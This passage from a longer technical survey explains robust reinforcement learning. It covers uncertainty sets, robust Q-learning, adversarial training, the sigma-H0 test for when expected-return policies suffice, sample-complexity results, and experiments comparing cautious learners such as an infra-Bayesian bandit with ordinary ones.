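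A designer can still run the step-by-step calculation on a set that isn't rectangular. The calculation then combines the worst odds from different models, even if no single model contains all of them. The result is a valid lower bound on the guaranteed return, but it may be too pessimistic. For instance, if cold weather makes one stretch of a path dangerous and warm weather another, the calculation assumes both dangers at once. Grand-Clément shows that if a closed, convex set is not rectangular at least by state, the robust Bellman equation gives the wrong answer for some choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor.

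### Other shapes of uncertainty set

Intervals limit each probability separately, while most other common sets use a radius, σ, to limit how far a whole distribution can be from the nominal one.

- A total variation set lets Nature move at most σ of the probability from some next states to others.
- A Kullback–Leibler set limits a measure of how much the two distributions' probabilities differ in ratio, so Nature cannot use a next state that the nominal model rules out.
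- A Wasserstein set limits the amount of probability moved, weighted by how far it moves, so small displacements to nearby states are cheap for Nature.
- A contamination set lets Nature choose the next state freely a fraction σ of the time and leaves the nominal odds in place otherwise.

In the interval example, a total variation set with a radius of 0.2 would give the same answer. Nature would move a probability of 0.2 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, reducing the value from 7.8 to 5.8.

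In other cases, the shape of the set changes the decision. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot uses a contamination set with σ = 0.1 at every step, so Nature can cause a fall anywhere. The ice is then worth 6.2, since the robot crosses it in one step. The dry path is worth about 1.8 because it gives Nature four chances to cause a fall. The worst-case learner therefore takes the ice, although the designer may have added the set to make the robot more careful. With intervals that allowed falls only on the ice, it chose the dry path.

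### Robust Q-learning

Value iteration requires the learner to know the nominal probabilities, or at least the bounds on them. Many learners have only a simulator or a stream of experience. Q-learning is a standard method for this situation. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Each time the learner takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the estimate a small way towards what it has just observed:

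Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

where V(s′) is the highest estimate among the actions in s′, and η is the step size. The learner never calculates the average over next states. Likely next states turn up more often and pull on the estimate more often, so over many small steps the estimate settles near the average.

A worst-case learner can't simply average the outcomes it experiences, because it needs an average under odds it never experiences. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) studies such a learner, which can practise only in one fixed simulator, the nominal model, but must find a policy that will cope with different odds afterwards.

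The contamination set has a simple solution. Nature's best use of its fraction σ is always to send the learner to the state with the lowest value, and the learner can look up which state that is in its own estimates. The worst-case average is therefore

(1 − σ) × (nominal average of V) + σ × (lowest V of any state)

Only the first part depends on the unknown odds, and ordinary samples are enough to estimate it. After each step, the learner replaces V(s′) with (1 − σ) V(s′) + σ min V. In the discounted case, the update becomes

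Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ ( (1 − σ) V(s′) + σ min V ) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose σ is 0.2, the next states are again worth 10, 4 and 0, and no state is worth less than 0. The learner records these values as 8, 3.2 and 0. Their average under the nominal odds is 6.24, which is exactly the worst case for this uncertainty set. The learner would choose the safe action, worth 6.5, instead, even though nothing unusual happened in the simulator.

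Total variation and Wasserstein sets are harder because their worst case is not a simple average over samples. Suppose the learner treated each sample as the whole nominal distribution and computed the worst case within a total variation radius of 0.2. It would record 8, 3.2 and 0 again, and its estimate would settle at 6.24, which is higher than the true worst case of 5.8. Taking more samples one at a time would not correct this error. The learner has to estimate the nominal distribution from several samples before it takes the minimum.

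This difference affects how much data the learner needs. Xu and colleagues analyse an actor-critic method, in which one part of the learner holds the policy and another estimates its value. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of state-action pairs for contamination sets, but with the square of that number for the other two. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the bound in all three cases. A learner may need fewer samples in practice.

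Xu and colleagues use long-run average reward, which removes the discount that made each sweep of value iteration reduce the error. They recover a similar guarantee by measuring the error in a way that ignores any constant added to all the values, since such a constant doesn't affect which action is best. Their proof assumes that, under every model in the set, the system keeps moving among its states and the effect of its starting state fades. This assumption limits how large the radius can be. The proof also assumes the set is rectangular by state and action, which they acknowledge rules out disturbances correlated across states.

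### Adversarial training

A table of Q-values is impractical for a walking robot, whose state includes the angle and speed of every joint. Such robots usually learn with neural networks instead. Their designers may also be unable to write down a set of transition probabilities. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which a second neural network plays the part of Nature.

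The first network controls the robot in a simulator. The second, the adversary, observes the same state and applies disturbing forces to parts of the robot's body, such as its feet. Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns to push when and where a push most reduces the robot's reward. The designer first holds the adversary fixed while the robot's network improves over several practice runs, then holds the robot's network fixed while the adversary improves, and repeats the cycle.

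The second half of the cycle uses reinforcement learning, instead of an exact method, to solve Nature's decision process from Grand-Clément's analysis. The adversary's allowed actions implicitly define the uncertainty set. A designer who lets the adversary push only on the feet, and only up to a certain force, has chosen a set of possible environments without listing any probabilities. Pinto and colleagues also intended such forces to stand in for other differences between a simulator and reality, such as errors in friction or mass.

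In exchange, the designer loses the guarantee, which value iteration with a rectangular set provides, of coming as close as desired to the true worst case. An adversary network finds only the attacks it learns, so the robot's return against it may be higher than the lowest return the permitted forces could cause. A poorly trained adversary therefore makes a policy look safer than it is. The alternating training may also fail to settle, with the robot learning to resist one kind of push and forgetting how to resist the last. One partial check is to freeze the finished policy and train several new adversaries against it from scratch. If any of them brings the return well below what the original adversary achieved, the policy is less robust than it seemed.

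## When is the expected-return policy robust enough already?

Planning for the worst case takes extra work and sometimes produces the same policy as maximising expected return. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) gives a test for when that work is unnecessary in problems where the learner maximises long-run average reward. The designer multiplies the radius σ by the bias span H₀, which measures how much the starting state matters under the nominal model. If the product is no larger than ε, the loss the designer will tolerate, some policy that is optimal for the nominal model is also good enough in the worst case.

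### The bias span

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each step on the road and nothing in the workshop. Under the nominal model, it never breaks down. If it starts in the workshop, the mechanic has a 20% chance of finishing the repair at each step, so the repair takes five steps on average. The robot's long-run average reward is 1 wherever it starts, because a few lost steps don't change the average over an unlimited run. But a robot that starts in the workshop falls an average of 5 points behind one that starts on the road, and it never catches up. The bias span, H₀, is the largest such lasting difference between any two starting states, so it is 5 here.

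To calculate it, Yang and colleagues use the Bellman equation for long-run average reward:

ρ + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) h(s′) ]

Here ρ is the best long-run average reward, and h(s), the bias, is the advantage in total reward from starting in state s. For the road, the equation is ρ + h(road) = 1 + h(road), so ρ is 1. For the workshop, substituting ρ = 1 gives 1 + h(workshop) = 0.2 h(road) + 0.8 h(workshop), so starting on the road is worth 5 points more than starting in the workshop.

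The robust version of the equation replaces the average over next states with the minimum of that average over the uncertainty set, and its solution has its own span, H_σ. Yang and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and count any span below 1 as 1. If an equation has several solutions, they use the one with the smallest span.

### The σH₀ bound

With a total variation set, Nature can move at most σ of the probability at each step. Moving probability from the best state to the worst loses H₀ per unit moved, so Nature can cause a loss of at most σH₀ per step. Since the long-run average ρ is also a reward per step, Nature can lower it by at most σH₀.

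The proof makes this exact. Let ρ* be the best average reward under the nominal model, and let π be a policy that takes a maximising action of the nominal equation in every state. Then for every model P in the uncertainty set,

ρ* − σH₀ + h(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s, π(s), s′) h(s′)

Now average both sides over the states that π visits in the long run under P. The average of h is the same before a step as after it, so h cancels, and the average reward of π under P is at least ρ* − σH₀. No policy can guarantee more than ρ*, because the nominal model is in the set too. Therefore

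ρ* − σH₀ ≤ guaranteed reward of π ≤ best guaranteed reward ≤ ρ*

and π loses at most σH₀ by comparison with the best worst-case policy.

Suppose the designer tolerates a loss of 0.05 per step. With H₀ at 5 and σ at 0.001, the bound is 0.005, a tenth of the tolerated loss, so planning on the nominal model is enough. With σ at 0.05, the bound is 0.25, so it no longer guarantees that the nominal policy's loss is tolerable, though it may still be.

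For example, suppose Nature can raise the robot's chance of a breakdown from zero to σ and lower its chance of leaving the workshop from 0.2 to 0.2 − σ. In the worst case, the robot spends a fraction 1 − 5σ of its time on the road, so its average reward falls by the full σH₀. Now suppose the robot also has a slow speed at which it never breaks down under any model. Whether it should use the slow speed depends on the reward it earns at that speed.

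| σ | Guaranteed reward at full speed | Best choice if slow speed earns 0.9 | Best choice if slow speed earns 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.995 | Full speed | Full speed |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | Slow speed | Full speed |

The nominal policy is full speed throughout. When σ is 0.05, the policy loses 0.15 if the slow speed earns 0.9 and nothing if the slow speed earns 0.7, although σ, H₀ and ε are the same in both cases. The bound doesn't depend on how good the cautious alternative is.

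The guarantee also covers only some nominally optimal policies. Suppose the robot can choose a second mechanic, who finishes with a probability of only 2% per step. Choosing this mechanic doesn't reduce the nominal long-run average, since the robot never returns to the workshop under the nominal model. But if σ is 0.001, the guaranteed reward falls to 0.95, ten times as far below 1 as with the first mechanic. A designer who relies on the bound needs a planner that also chooses good actions in states the robot never reaches under the nominal model. Planning with a discount close to 1 works here, because a slower repair lowers the discounted return from the workshop.

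By the same inequalities, the best worst-case policy gives up at most σH₀ in reward under the nominal model, because it earns at least its guaranteed reward there. When σH₀ is tiny, the expected-return policy and the worst-case policy are each nearly optimal by the other's criterion.

### Unpredictability, recovery and tolerance

In this test, σ measures how unpredictable the environment is, H₀ measures how much return is lost by landing in a bad state, and ε is the loss the designer will tolerate. The choice depends on both σ and H₀. Suppose σ is 0.001 but a repair takes 200 steps on average. H₀ is then 200, the bound is 0.2, and full speed guarantees only 0.8. A slow speed that earns 0.9 is better by 0.1, which is twice ε. If instead σ is 0.05 but every repair nominally takes one step, H₀ is 1 and the bound is 0.05. The nominal policy is then good enough, even though the environment is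 less predictable, because the robot recovers quickly.

H₀ has to cover every state in the model, even those the robot could not physically reach in one step, because a total variation set lets Nature send the robot to any of them. One disastrous state can therefore raise H₀ for the whole problem and make the bound far too pessimistic for a robot that is nowhere near that state.

### When the spans are known

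The bound assumes that the designer can plan on the exact nominal model, but in practice the learner has to estimate it. Yang and colleagues give two algorithms for a learner with a simulator that can produce N sample transitions for every state and action. Both estimate the nominal probabilities from these samples and then solve discounted problems, for which repeated sweeps converge.

The first algorithm takes both spans as inputs and chooses between two branches:

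- If H₀ is smaller than H_σ and 7σH₀ is at most ε, solve the nominal problem with γ = 1 − ε/(20H₀).
- Otherwise, solve the robust problem with γ = 1 − ε/(3H_σ).

With H₀ at 5 and ε at 0.05, the nominal branch uses a discount factor of 0.9995, which gives an effective horizon of about 2,000 steps. A much lower factor would make the discounted problem a poor substitute for the long-run average, while a much higher one would let errors in the estimated probabilities build up over too many steps.

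The factor of 7 makes the test stricter than the bound, presumably because the proof must also allow for sampling error and discounting. When σ is 0.001, 7σH₀ is 0.035, which passes. The largest σ that passes is about 0.0014, compared with 0.01 under the bound alone.

Requiring H₀ to be smaller than H_σ saves data. Given enough samples, the robust branch always meets the tolerance, so the nominal branch is useful only when it needs fewer samples. Which span is smaller depends on where the uncertainty lies. If breakdowns are impossible but the chance of leaving the workshop could be as low as 10%, H_σ is 10 while H₀ is 5. If the chance of leaving the workshop is known exactly but breakdowns could happen in up to 5% of steps, H_σ is only 4, because being on the road is worth less to a robot that may soon break down. Yang and colleagues prove with a similar two-state example that, at any positive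 radius, H₀ and H_σ can take any pair of values from 1 upwards.

### When the spans are unknown

A designer will rarely know either span in advance. The second algorithm manages without them by building both kinds of policy and comparing their guarantees:

1. Split the samples into two batches and estimate the nominal model from each.
2. List discount factors that get closer and closer to 1: 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, up to a limit set by the number of samples.
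3. For each discount factor, find the best nominal policy using the first batch and the best worst-case policy using the second.
4. Use the second batch to estimate the worst-case reward per step of every candidate, and subtract a penalty for sampling error. The result is a lower confidence bound.
5. Keep the policy with the highest lower confidence bound.

The nominal candidates come from a different batch so that chance errors in the first batch cannot make them look better than they are. With high probability, every candidate's true worst-case reward is at least as high as its lower confidence bound. With enough data, at least one candidate has a lower confidence bound within ε of the best possible worst-case reward. The candidate with the highest bound then has a true worst-case reward within ε of the best possible, whether or not it is nominal.

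Yang and colleagues tested this algorithm on a four-state problem with a tolerance of 0.002, varying σH₀ from 0.2 to 2 times the tolerance. The algorithm kept nominal policies when σH₀ was small and worst-case policies when it was large, switching between about 0.7 and 1.3 times the tolerance. The first algorithm's stricter test would have ruled out the nominal branch over the whole range. The nominal policy's guaranteed reward fell as σ grew, but all 26,100 trials ended with a policy within the tolerance.

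This is good evidence that σH₀ is the right scale, but not that the algorithm is practical. Yang and colleagues designed the problem for the test, hand-picked three constants that the theory doesn't specify, and gave the algorithm ten times as many samples as the theoretical formula gives. At this tolerance, that is at least 2.5 million samples for each state-action pair.

### What robustness costs in data

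Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen tolerance ε. For ordinary learners that maximise long-run average reward, the number of samples per state and action is proportional to H₀/ε². Yang and colleagues prove that for worst-case learners it is proportional to a factor divided by ε², where the factor depends on the two spans and on whether σH₀ is within the tolerance.

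| | σH₀ well below ε | σH₀ well above ε |
|---|---|---|
| H_σ no larger than H₀ | H_σ | H_σ + σH_σ² |
| H₀ smaller than H_σ | H₀ | H₀ + σH_σ² |

Both algorithms achieve these rates up to constant and logarithmic factors. For small tolerances, a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem with the given spans. So when σH₀ is well within the tolerance, a worst-case guarantee needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to the same factors.

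Otherwise, the extra term σH_σ² can dominate. When the two spans are equal, it exceeds the first term if σ times the span is more than 1. If both spans are 20 and σ is 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 400 = 40, which raises the leading factor from 20 to 60. At a tolerance of 0.01, the number of samples per state and action then rises from 200,000 to 600,000, before constants and logarithms. If both spans are 5 and σ is 0.05, the factor rises only from 5 to 6.25. Earlier guarantees by Roch and colleagues grew with the square of a span at least as large as H_σ, which would make the factor 400 or more in the first example.

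The extra data is necessary because small differences under the nominal model can become large in the worst case. Suppose a robot looks for jobs that pay 1 point per step. It has a 12% chance per step of finding a job in one district and a 13% chance in another, and a job has a 2% chance per step of ending. The robot then works about 86% of the time in the first district and 87% in the second. At a tolerance of 0.05, an expected-return learner doesn't need to determine which district is better.

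Now suppose that Nature can lower the chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points but cannot change how long jobs last. The chances fall to 2% and 3%, so the robot works 50% and 60% of the time in the two districts, respectively. A worst-case learner has to tell the districts apart using only a simulator in which they look nearly the same. Yang and colleagues build their lower bound from pairs of problems like this, in which two actions differ slightly in their chance of reaching a rewarding state.

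Simulations also measured how many samples the first algorithm needed to find a good enough policy 95% of the time. This number grew in proportion to σ and to the square of H_σ in problems where the extra term dominated, and in proportion to the smaller span in problems where that span dominated.

### When robustness needs less data

In the two-district example, Nature can interfere with the search for a job but not with the job itself. If Nature could interfere equally everywhere, the amount of data needed would change, because at every step Nature could send the learner to the worst state with probability σ. A good position would then last at most about 1/σ steps on average. Since rewards are at most 1 per step, H_σ could not exceed 1/σ, so the extra term σH_σ² could not exceed H_σ. A span of 20 with a σ of 0.1 is therefore possible only when some states or actions have a smaller radius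 than others.

In discounted problems with the same radius everywhere, robustness can even reduce the data needed. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, list the known rates. For a fixed tolerance, the number of samples per state and action is proportional to:

- Ordinary learner: 1/(1 − γ)³
- Worst-case learner with a total variation set: 1/(1 − γ)² times the smaller of 1/σ and 1/(1 − γ)

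With γ at 0.99 and σ at 0.1, these come to 1,000,000 and 100,000. The worst-case learner needs about a tenth of the data because Nature's interference brings the values of the states closer together. Two states' values can differ by up to 100 points for the ordinary learner but by only about 9 for the worst-case learner, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. However, the two learners are solving different problems, and a good worst-case policy found with the smaller sample may perform poorly under the nominal model.

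Other uncertainty sets can increase the data needed for robustness in discounted problems. For a chi-square set, which limits the squared differences in probability relative to the nominal values, the known lower bound is the ordinary rate multiplied by about 1 + σ/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, this factor is 11 instead of a tenth, although a radius of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in both sets.

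For Kullback–Leibler sets, Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed can depend on the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. When the radius is very large, the worst case can make any possible next state certain. The learner then only needs to learn which transitions are possible, and the number of samples no longer depends on the tolerance. A designer therefore can't say whether robustness needs more data without choosing the shape of the set and where the uncertainty applies.

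### Where the test applies

The test and both algorithms apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the learner can keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair. This excludes a walking robot, for example. Chen and colleagues defend starting with finite problems because researchers only recently settled the basic limits for several of them, but they acknowledge that sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings. The test and algorithms also require a total variation uncertainty set that is rectangular by state and action.

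The learner also needs a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. Chen and colleagues point out that such a simulator removes the need to explore. A real robot can't be put into every awkward position hundreds of thousands of times, and a learner that must reach rare states by exploring may need far more data. Yang and colleagues don't resolve that case.

Their proofs also rely on the unichain assumption, which requires that under each policy and each model in the set, the process ends up moving among a single group of states, wherever it starts. The robot with the workshop satisfies this while σ is below 0.2. At 0.2, the set includes a model in which a robot on the road stays there for ever and a robot in the workshop never leaves. The crowd example of Baumann and colleagues also fails the assumption, because a robot that always takes the safe route delivers for ever if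 it starts intact and earns nothing if it starts destroyed. The test therefore cannot be used for many problems with irreversible accidents, which are often the main reason for wanting a cautious learner.

Finally, the designer has to supply the radius σ. The samples come from the nominal model, so no number of them can show how far the real environment might differ from it. The second algorithm can use data to determine which kind of policy to use, but only for the σ it is given. With H₀ at 5 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound guarantees the nominal policy for σ up to 0.01. A designer who can't tell whether the true σ is 0.005 or 0.02 doesn't know whether that guarantee applies.

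## What does caution cost in a benign environment, and what does it save in a dangerous one?

A designer who doesn't know the true radius may choose an expected-return learner and then face a shift it doesn't account for, or choose a worst-case learner for a danger that never occurs. Several experiments measure the harm from each mistake by running both kinds of learner in mild and harsh versions of the same task. The most detailed is the second bandit experiment by Aryal and colleagues, in which the better-looking arm is sometimes a trap. Their cautious learner takes the worst case over some things and the average over others.

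### The infra-Bayesian learner

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. An infra-Bayesian learner averages over the possibilities it has probabilities for and uses the worst case among the rest. Before any data arrive, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The theory mainly adds a way to update on data that keeps the learner from abandoning its own plans.

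Suppose a robot is equally likely to find a gate open or shut, and it has two models of what lies beyond. If the gate is shut, the robot earns 10 points under model A and nothing under model B. If the gate is open, it can take a safe path worth 4 points under both models, or a risky path worth 2 points under A and 8 under B.

| Plan if the gate is open | Expected return under A | Expected return under B | Minimum |
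|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky path | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The risky path is the better plan in advance. Suppose the gate then turns out to be open. A learner that forgot about the shut gate would compare a minimum of 4 on the safe path with a minimum of 2 on the risky one and switch to the safe path. Yet it has learned nothing about which model is true, because the gate was equally likely to be open under both.

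The infra-Bayesian learner avoids this by giving each model an offset that records the value of the branches the observation ruled out. Model A's offset is 5 points, for the shut gate, and model B's is 0. The learner therefore still compares 2 with 4 and takes the risky path as planned.

When the learner has only one hypothesis in its set, this update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues tested this in their program on four ordinary two-armed bandits, and its results were identical to a standard Bayesian learner's when both used the same random numbers. Their program is a proof of concept for problems with no changing states and few possible outcomes.

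### The trap bandit

At the start of each run, one arm gets a 70% chance of returning 1 point and the other gets a 30% chance. The world is also either safe, in which case the arms return only 1 or 0, or risky, in which case the better-looking arm sometimes returns −1000 instead. The published regrets imply that this happens on 1% of pulls and that a run lasts 100 pulls.

With those values, the trapped arm averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points per pull, and the other arm averages 0.3. Pulling the wrong arm therefore scores 9.6 points less on average than pulling the right one in a risky world, but only 0.4 less in a safe one.

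The infra-Bayesian learner has probabilities for which arm is which, but none for whether the world is safe or risky. Suppose that after a few pulls it is 80% sure that arm 1 is the better-looking one. Leaving the offsets aside, it values the next pull as follows:

| | Average in a safe world | Average in a risky world | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.62 | −7.38 | −7.38 |
| Arm 2 | 0.38 | −1.62 | −1.62 |

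It pulls arm 2. A Bayesian learner that gives risky worlds a probability of 1% values arm 1 at 0.54 and arm 2 at 0.36, so it pulls arm 1.

The infra-Bayesian learner accepts a risk if it is small enough, as did the worst-case learner that took Harsanyi's Chicago job. If the trap gave a reward of −1000 on fewer than 1 pull in 2,500, the better-looking arm would have an expected reward above 0.3 even in a risky world, and the learner would choose it.

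Aryal and colleagues ran the learners in two settings, one where 99% of worlds were risky and one where 1% were. They used two kinds of Bayesian learner: a greedy one, which pulls the arm with the highest expected reward, and a Thompson sampling one, which picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were true. The prior in the table is the probability each Bayesian learner initially gave to the world being risky.

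| Setting | Learner | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling, prior 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
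| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| Mostly safe | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Mostly safe | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

Regret here counts expected losses, so a pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 whether or not the −1000 comes up.

In the mostly risky setting, caution saved nothing compared with a greedy Bayesian learner that had the right prior. It saved 600 points at the median compared with a Bayesian learner that was 99% sure the world was safe. That learner keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe proves that the world is risky. With a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, about 63% of runs would include one within 100 pulls, close to the 65% in the table. Thompson sampling barely helped, because a learner that gives risky worlds a 1% probability rarely samples one.

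The infra-Bayesian learner also had some bad runs. A regret of 144 corresponds to 15 pulls of the trapped arm, presumably in runs where chance early results misled the learner about which arm was which.

In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian learner's median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian learner's. It was close to the maximum of 40, which comes from pulling the worse arm all 100 times. A longer run wouldn't have helped, because the arm the learner prefers behaves identically in safe and risky worlds. The learner can't tell from pulling it which kind of world it is in, so in a safe world it keeps losing 0.4 points per pull.

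### A break-even probability

How likely must danger be for this caution to pay? Let q be the probability of facing the mostly risky setting and not the mostly safe one. Compared with a greedy Bayesian learner with a prior of 0.01, the infra-Bayesian learner saves 609.6 − 9.6, or 600 points, in the first setting and gives up 39.6 − 0.4, or 39.2 points, in the second. It comes out ahead if

600q > 39.2(1 − q)

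that is, if q is above 39.2/639.2, or about 6%.

This calculation is only illustrative because it treats medians as means, and a median can hide rare disasters. In the mostly safe setting, 1% of worlds are still risky, and with a 1% trap the greedy learner's average regret in those worlds is about 609. Those worlds add about 6 points to its mean regret but don't visibly change its median of 0.4. The infra-Bayesian learner's median also understates its mean regret. Its catastrophe rate of 4% suggests about four pulls of the trapped arm per run, for a mean regret of nearly 40 in the mostly risky setting. Roughly correcting for both puts the break-even probability between 5% and 6%, so using medians instead of means makes little difference here.

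The length of the run matters much more. A greedy learner that abandons the trapped arm after its first catastrophe pulls it at most 100 times on average, however long the run, so its expected regret in a risky world stays below about 960 points. A cautious learner's regret in a safe world has no such limit. Over 10,000 pulls it would be about 4,000 points, and the break-even probability would rise to roughly 80%. This assumes the greedy learner survives the catastrophe and can use what it has learned.

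The calculation is also somewhat circular, because it requires the probability that the infra-Bayesian learner is supposed to do without. A designer who could say whether q was above 6% would have a prior to give to a Bayesian learner. That prior wouldn't need to be precise. If r is the probability of a risky world, the better-looking arm is worth 0.7 − 10r per pull, which is less than 0.3 when r is above 4%. A greedy Bayesian learner with a prior of 10% would therefore have avoided the trap almost as reliably as the infra-Bayesian learner did, and would have given up nearly as much reward in the mostly safe setting.

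The experiment therefore shows the damage that a confident and mistaken prior can do, not that Bayesian learners in general are reckless. Taking the minimum puts the learner on the cautious side of the 4% threshold without anyone having to calculate it. This helps when nobody can judge how common risky worlds are, but it sacrifices a lot of expected return when someone can.

### Gradual shifts

The trap bandit compares two extremes. Other experiments vary the environment gradually, which can show where the learners' ranking changes. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example using the recycling robot, a textbook problem. The robot collects empty cans and has a battery that is either high or low. It can search for a can, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. If a search finds nothing, the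 battery runs out and a person has to carry the robot home.

The learners trained in an environment where a search succeeded half the time. The worst-case learners used a radius of 0.4, which in a total variation set allows the chance of success to fall as low as 10%. They learned to wait when the battery was low, while ordinary Q-learning learned to search. Wang and colleagues then let the chance of success vary by up to x on either side of 50% and recorded each policy's worst result in that range. When x was small, ordinary Q-learning earned more. As x grew, its reward fell quickly while the worst-case learners' reward stayed steady, and eventually the worst-case learners earned more.

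The reversal makes sense, because waiting suits a world in which searches usually fail, and a test with a small x never comes close to those conditions. But the test favours caution, because at every x it counts only the lowest chance of success in the range. It leaves out the possibility that searches become *more* successful, which would favour ordinary Q-learning.

In the second experiment, a warehouse manager decides each month how many items to order. The manager loses 1 point for each item ordered and 3 for each item in stock. Each item sold earns 5 points, but if the stock doesn't cover that month's demand, nothing is sold and the manager loses 15. In training, demand was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16. In the tests, two neighbouring levels of demand were more likely than the rest.

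Ordinary Q-learning again earned more than the worst-case learners when the change was small, and less when it was large. When a moderately large change raised the combined probability of the two favoured levels from about 12% to 34%, the worst-case learners were ahead at the various levels Wang and colleagues tried. This test is fairer than the one with the recycling robot because it measures what each policy earns under a particular change, instead of taking the worst result over a range.

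Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) found that caution similarly reduced performance near the training conditions in a small grid world (*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*). The learner walks from one corner to a goal in another, with a cliff between them. It loses 1 point for falling off and earns 1 for reaching the goal. In training, 10% of moves went in a direction the learner hadn't chosen, and the uncertainty set allowed this slip rate to rise to about 19.5%.

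The worst-case learner took a route that kept away from the cliff. The ordinary learner's policy earned more near the 10% slip rate, but the worst-case learner stayed closer to the best worst-case policy over the range up to 19.5%. Mandal and colleagues calculated that best policy exactly, as well as the value of every learned policy at each slip rate, so luck in the test runs did not affect the comparison.

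### Cheap caution: a pendulum with reversed commands

Caution reduced performance much less in their other experiment, which used a neural network to swing a pendulum up and balance it. At each step the controller can apply a torque in either direction or none. A fault sometimes reverses the torque. Both kinds of learner trained with a fault rate of 10%, and the worst-case learner's uncertainty set covered rates from 0 to 25%.

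The comparison is fairly well controlled. In every repetition, the learners shared their first 150,000 steps of ordinary training, then continued separately from the same network and stored experience. Mandal and colleagues chose the settings using five repetitions and reported results from ten others. They tested each policy for 100 episodes at each fault rate, with the same starting positions and random faults for all learners.

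At fault rates of 0 and 5%, both milder than in training, the learners' returns differed little. The worst-case learner's advantage grew as the fault rate rose from 10% to 25%. At 25%, it earned about 129 more points per episode than the ordinary learner, with a 95% confidence interval from 95 to 164. A second worst-case version, with a different network for its worst-case calculations, earned about 125 more. In this experiment, worst-case learning therefore raised return substantially when faults were frequent and did not clearly lower it when they were rare, and the learners' ranking did not clearly change.

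One likely reason is that caution in the trap bandit and the recycling robot means choosing an option that earns less when nothing goes wrong, such as waiting for a can, and the pendulum has no equivalent. A cautious pendulum controller still has to swing the pendulum up, and the movements that leave room for a reversed command may be nearly as good when no command is reversed. The ordinary learner had also practised with faults from the start, just as the cautious one had. A pendulum is very simple compared with the machines in the large robotics benchmarks, so these results may not carry over to more complicated machines.

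### Suspiciously cheap caution: gambling and ice

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) compared planners that simulate many possible futures from the current state before choosing an action. The worst-case versions used a radius of 0.5.

In the gambler's problem, a player has to reach a target sum through a series of bets. Dam and colleagues ran the planners with an assumed win probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 for each bet, then tested them at other probabilities. They report that when the assumed probability was at least 0.5, the ordinary planner often staked a large sum on a single bet, which failed badly when the true probability was lower. The worst-case planners made a series of smaller bets and had more consistent success rates.

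Smaller bets, however, are safer only when the odds favour the player. Suppose the player starts halfway to the target and either stakes everything once or repeatedly bets a tenth of the target:

| True chance of winning a bet | Success with one large bet | Success with repeated small bets |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 12% |

If the planner expected to win 80% of bets and the true rate is 60%, small bets help a great deal. If the true rate is 40%, they do much worse than bold bets, because each extra bet exposes the player to unfavourable odds again. A classic result in probability theory is that no strategy beats bold betting when the odds are against the player. The ranking of the two strategies therefore reverses at 50%, so smaller bets alone cannot explain an advantage for the worst-case planners below 50%, at least for a player who starts halfway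 to the goal.

Dam and colleagues also tested the planners on Frozen Lake, a grid on which the player has to reach a goal without falling through the ice. A move fails with some probability, the slip rate. These are the success rates when the planners assumed a slip rate of 30%:

| Planner | True slip rate 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Worst-case, total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
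| Worst-case, chi-square | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Worst-case, Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The worst-case planners won in every environment, and two of them had their largest lead, in percentage points, in the mildest one. Taken at face value, these results show that caution did not reduce performance on the ice.

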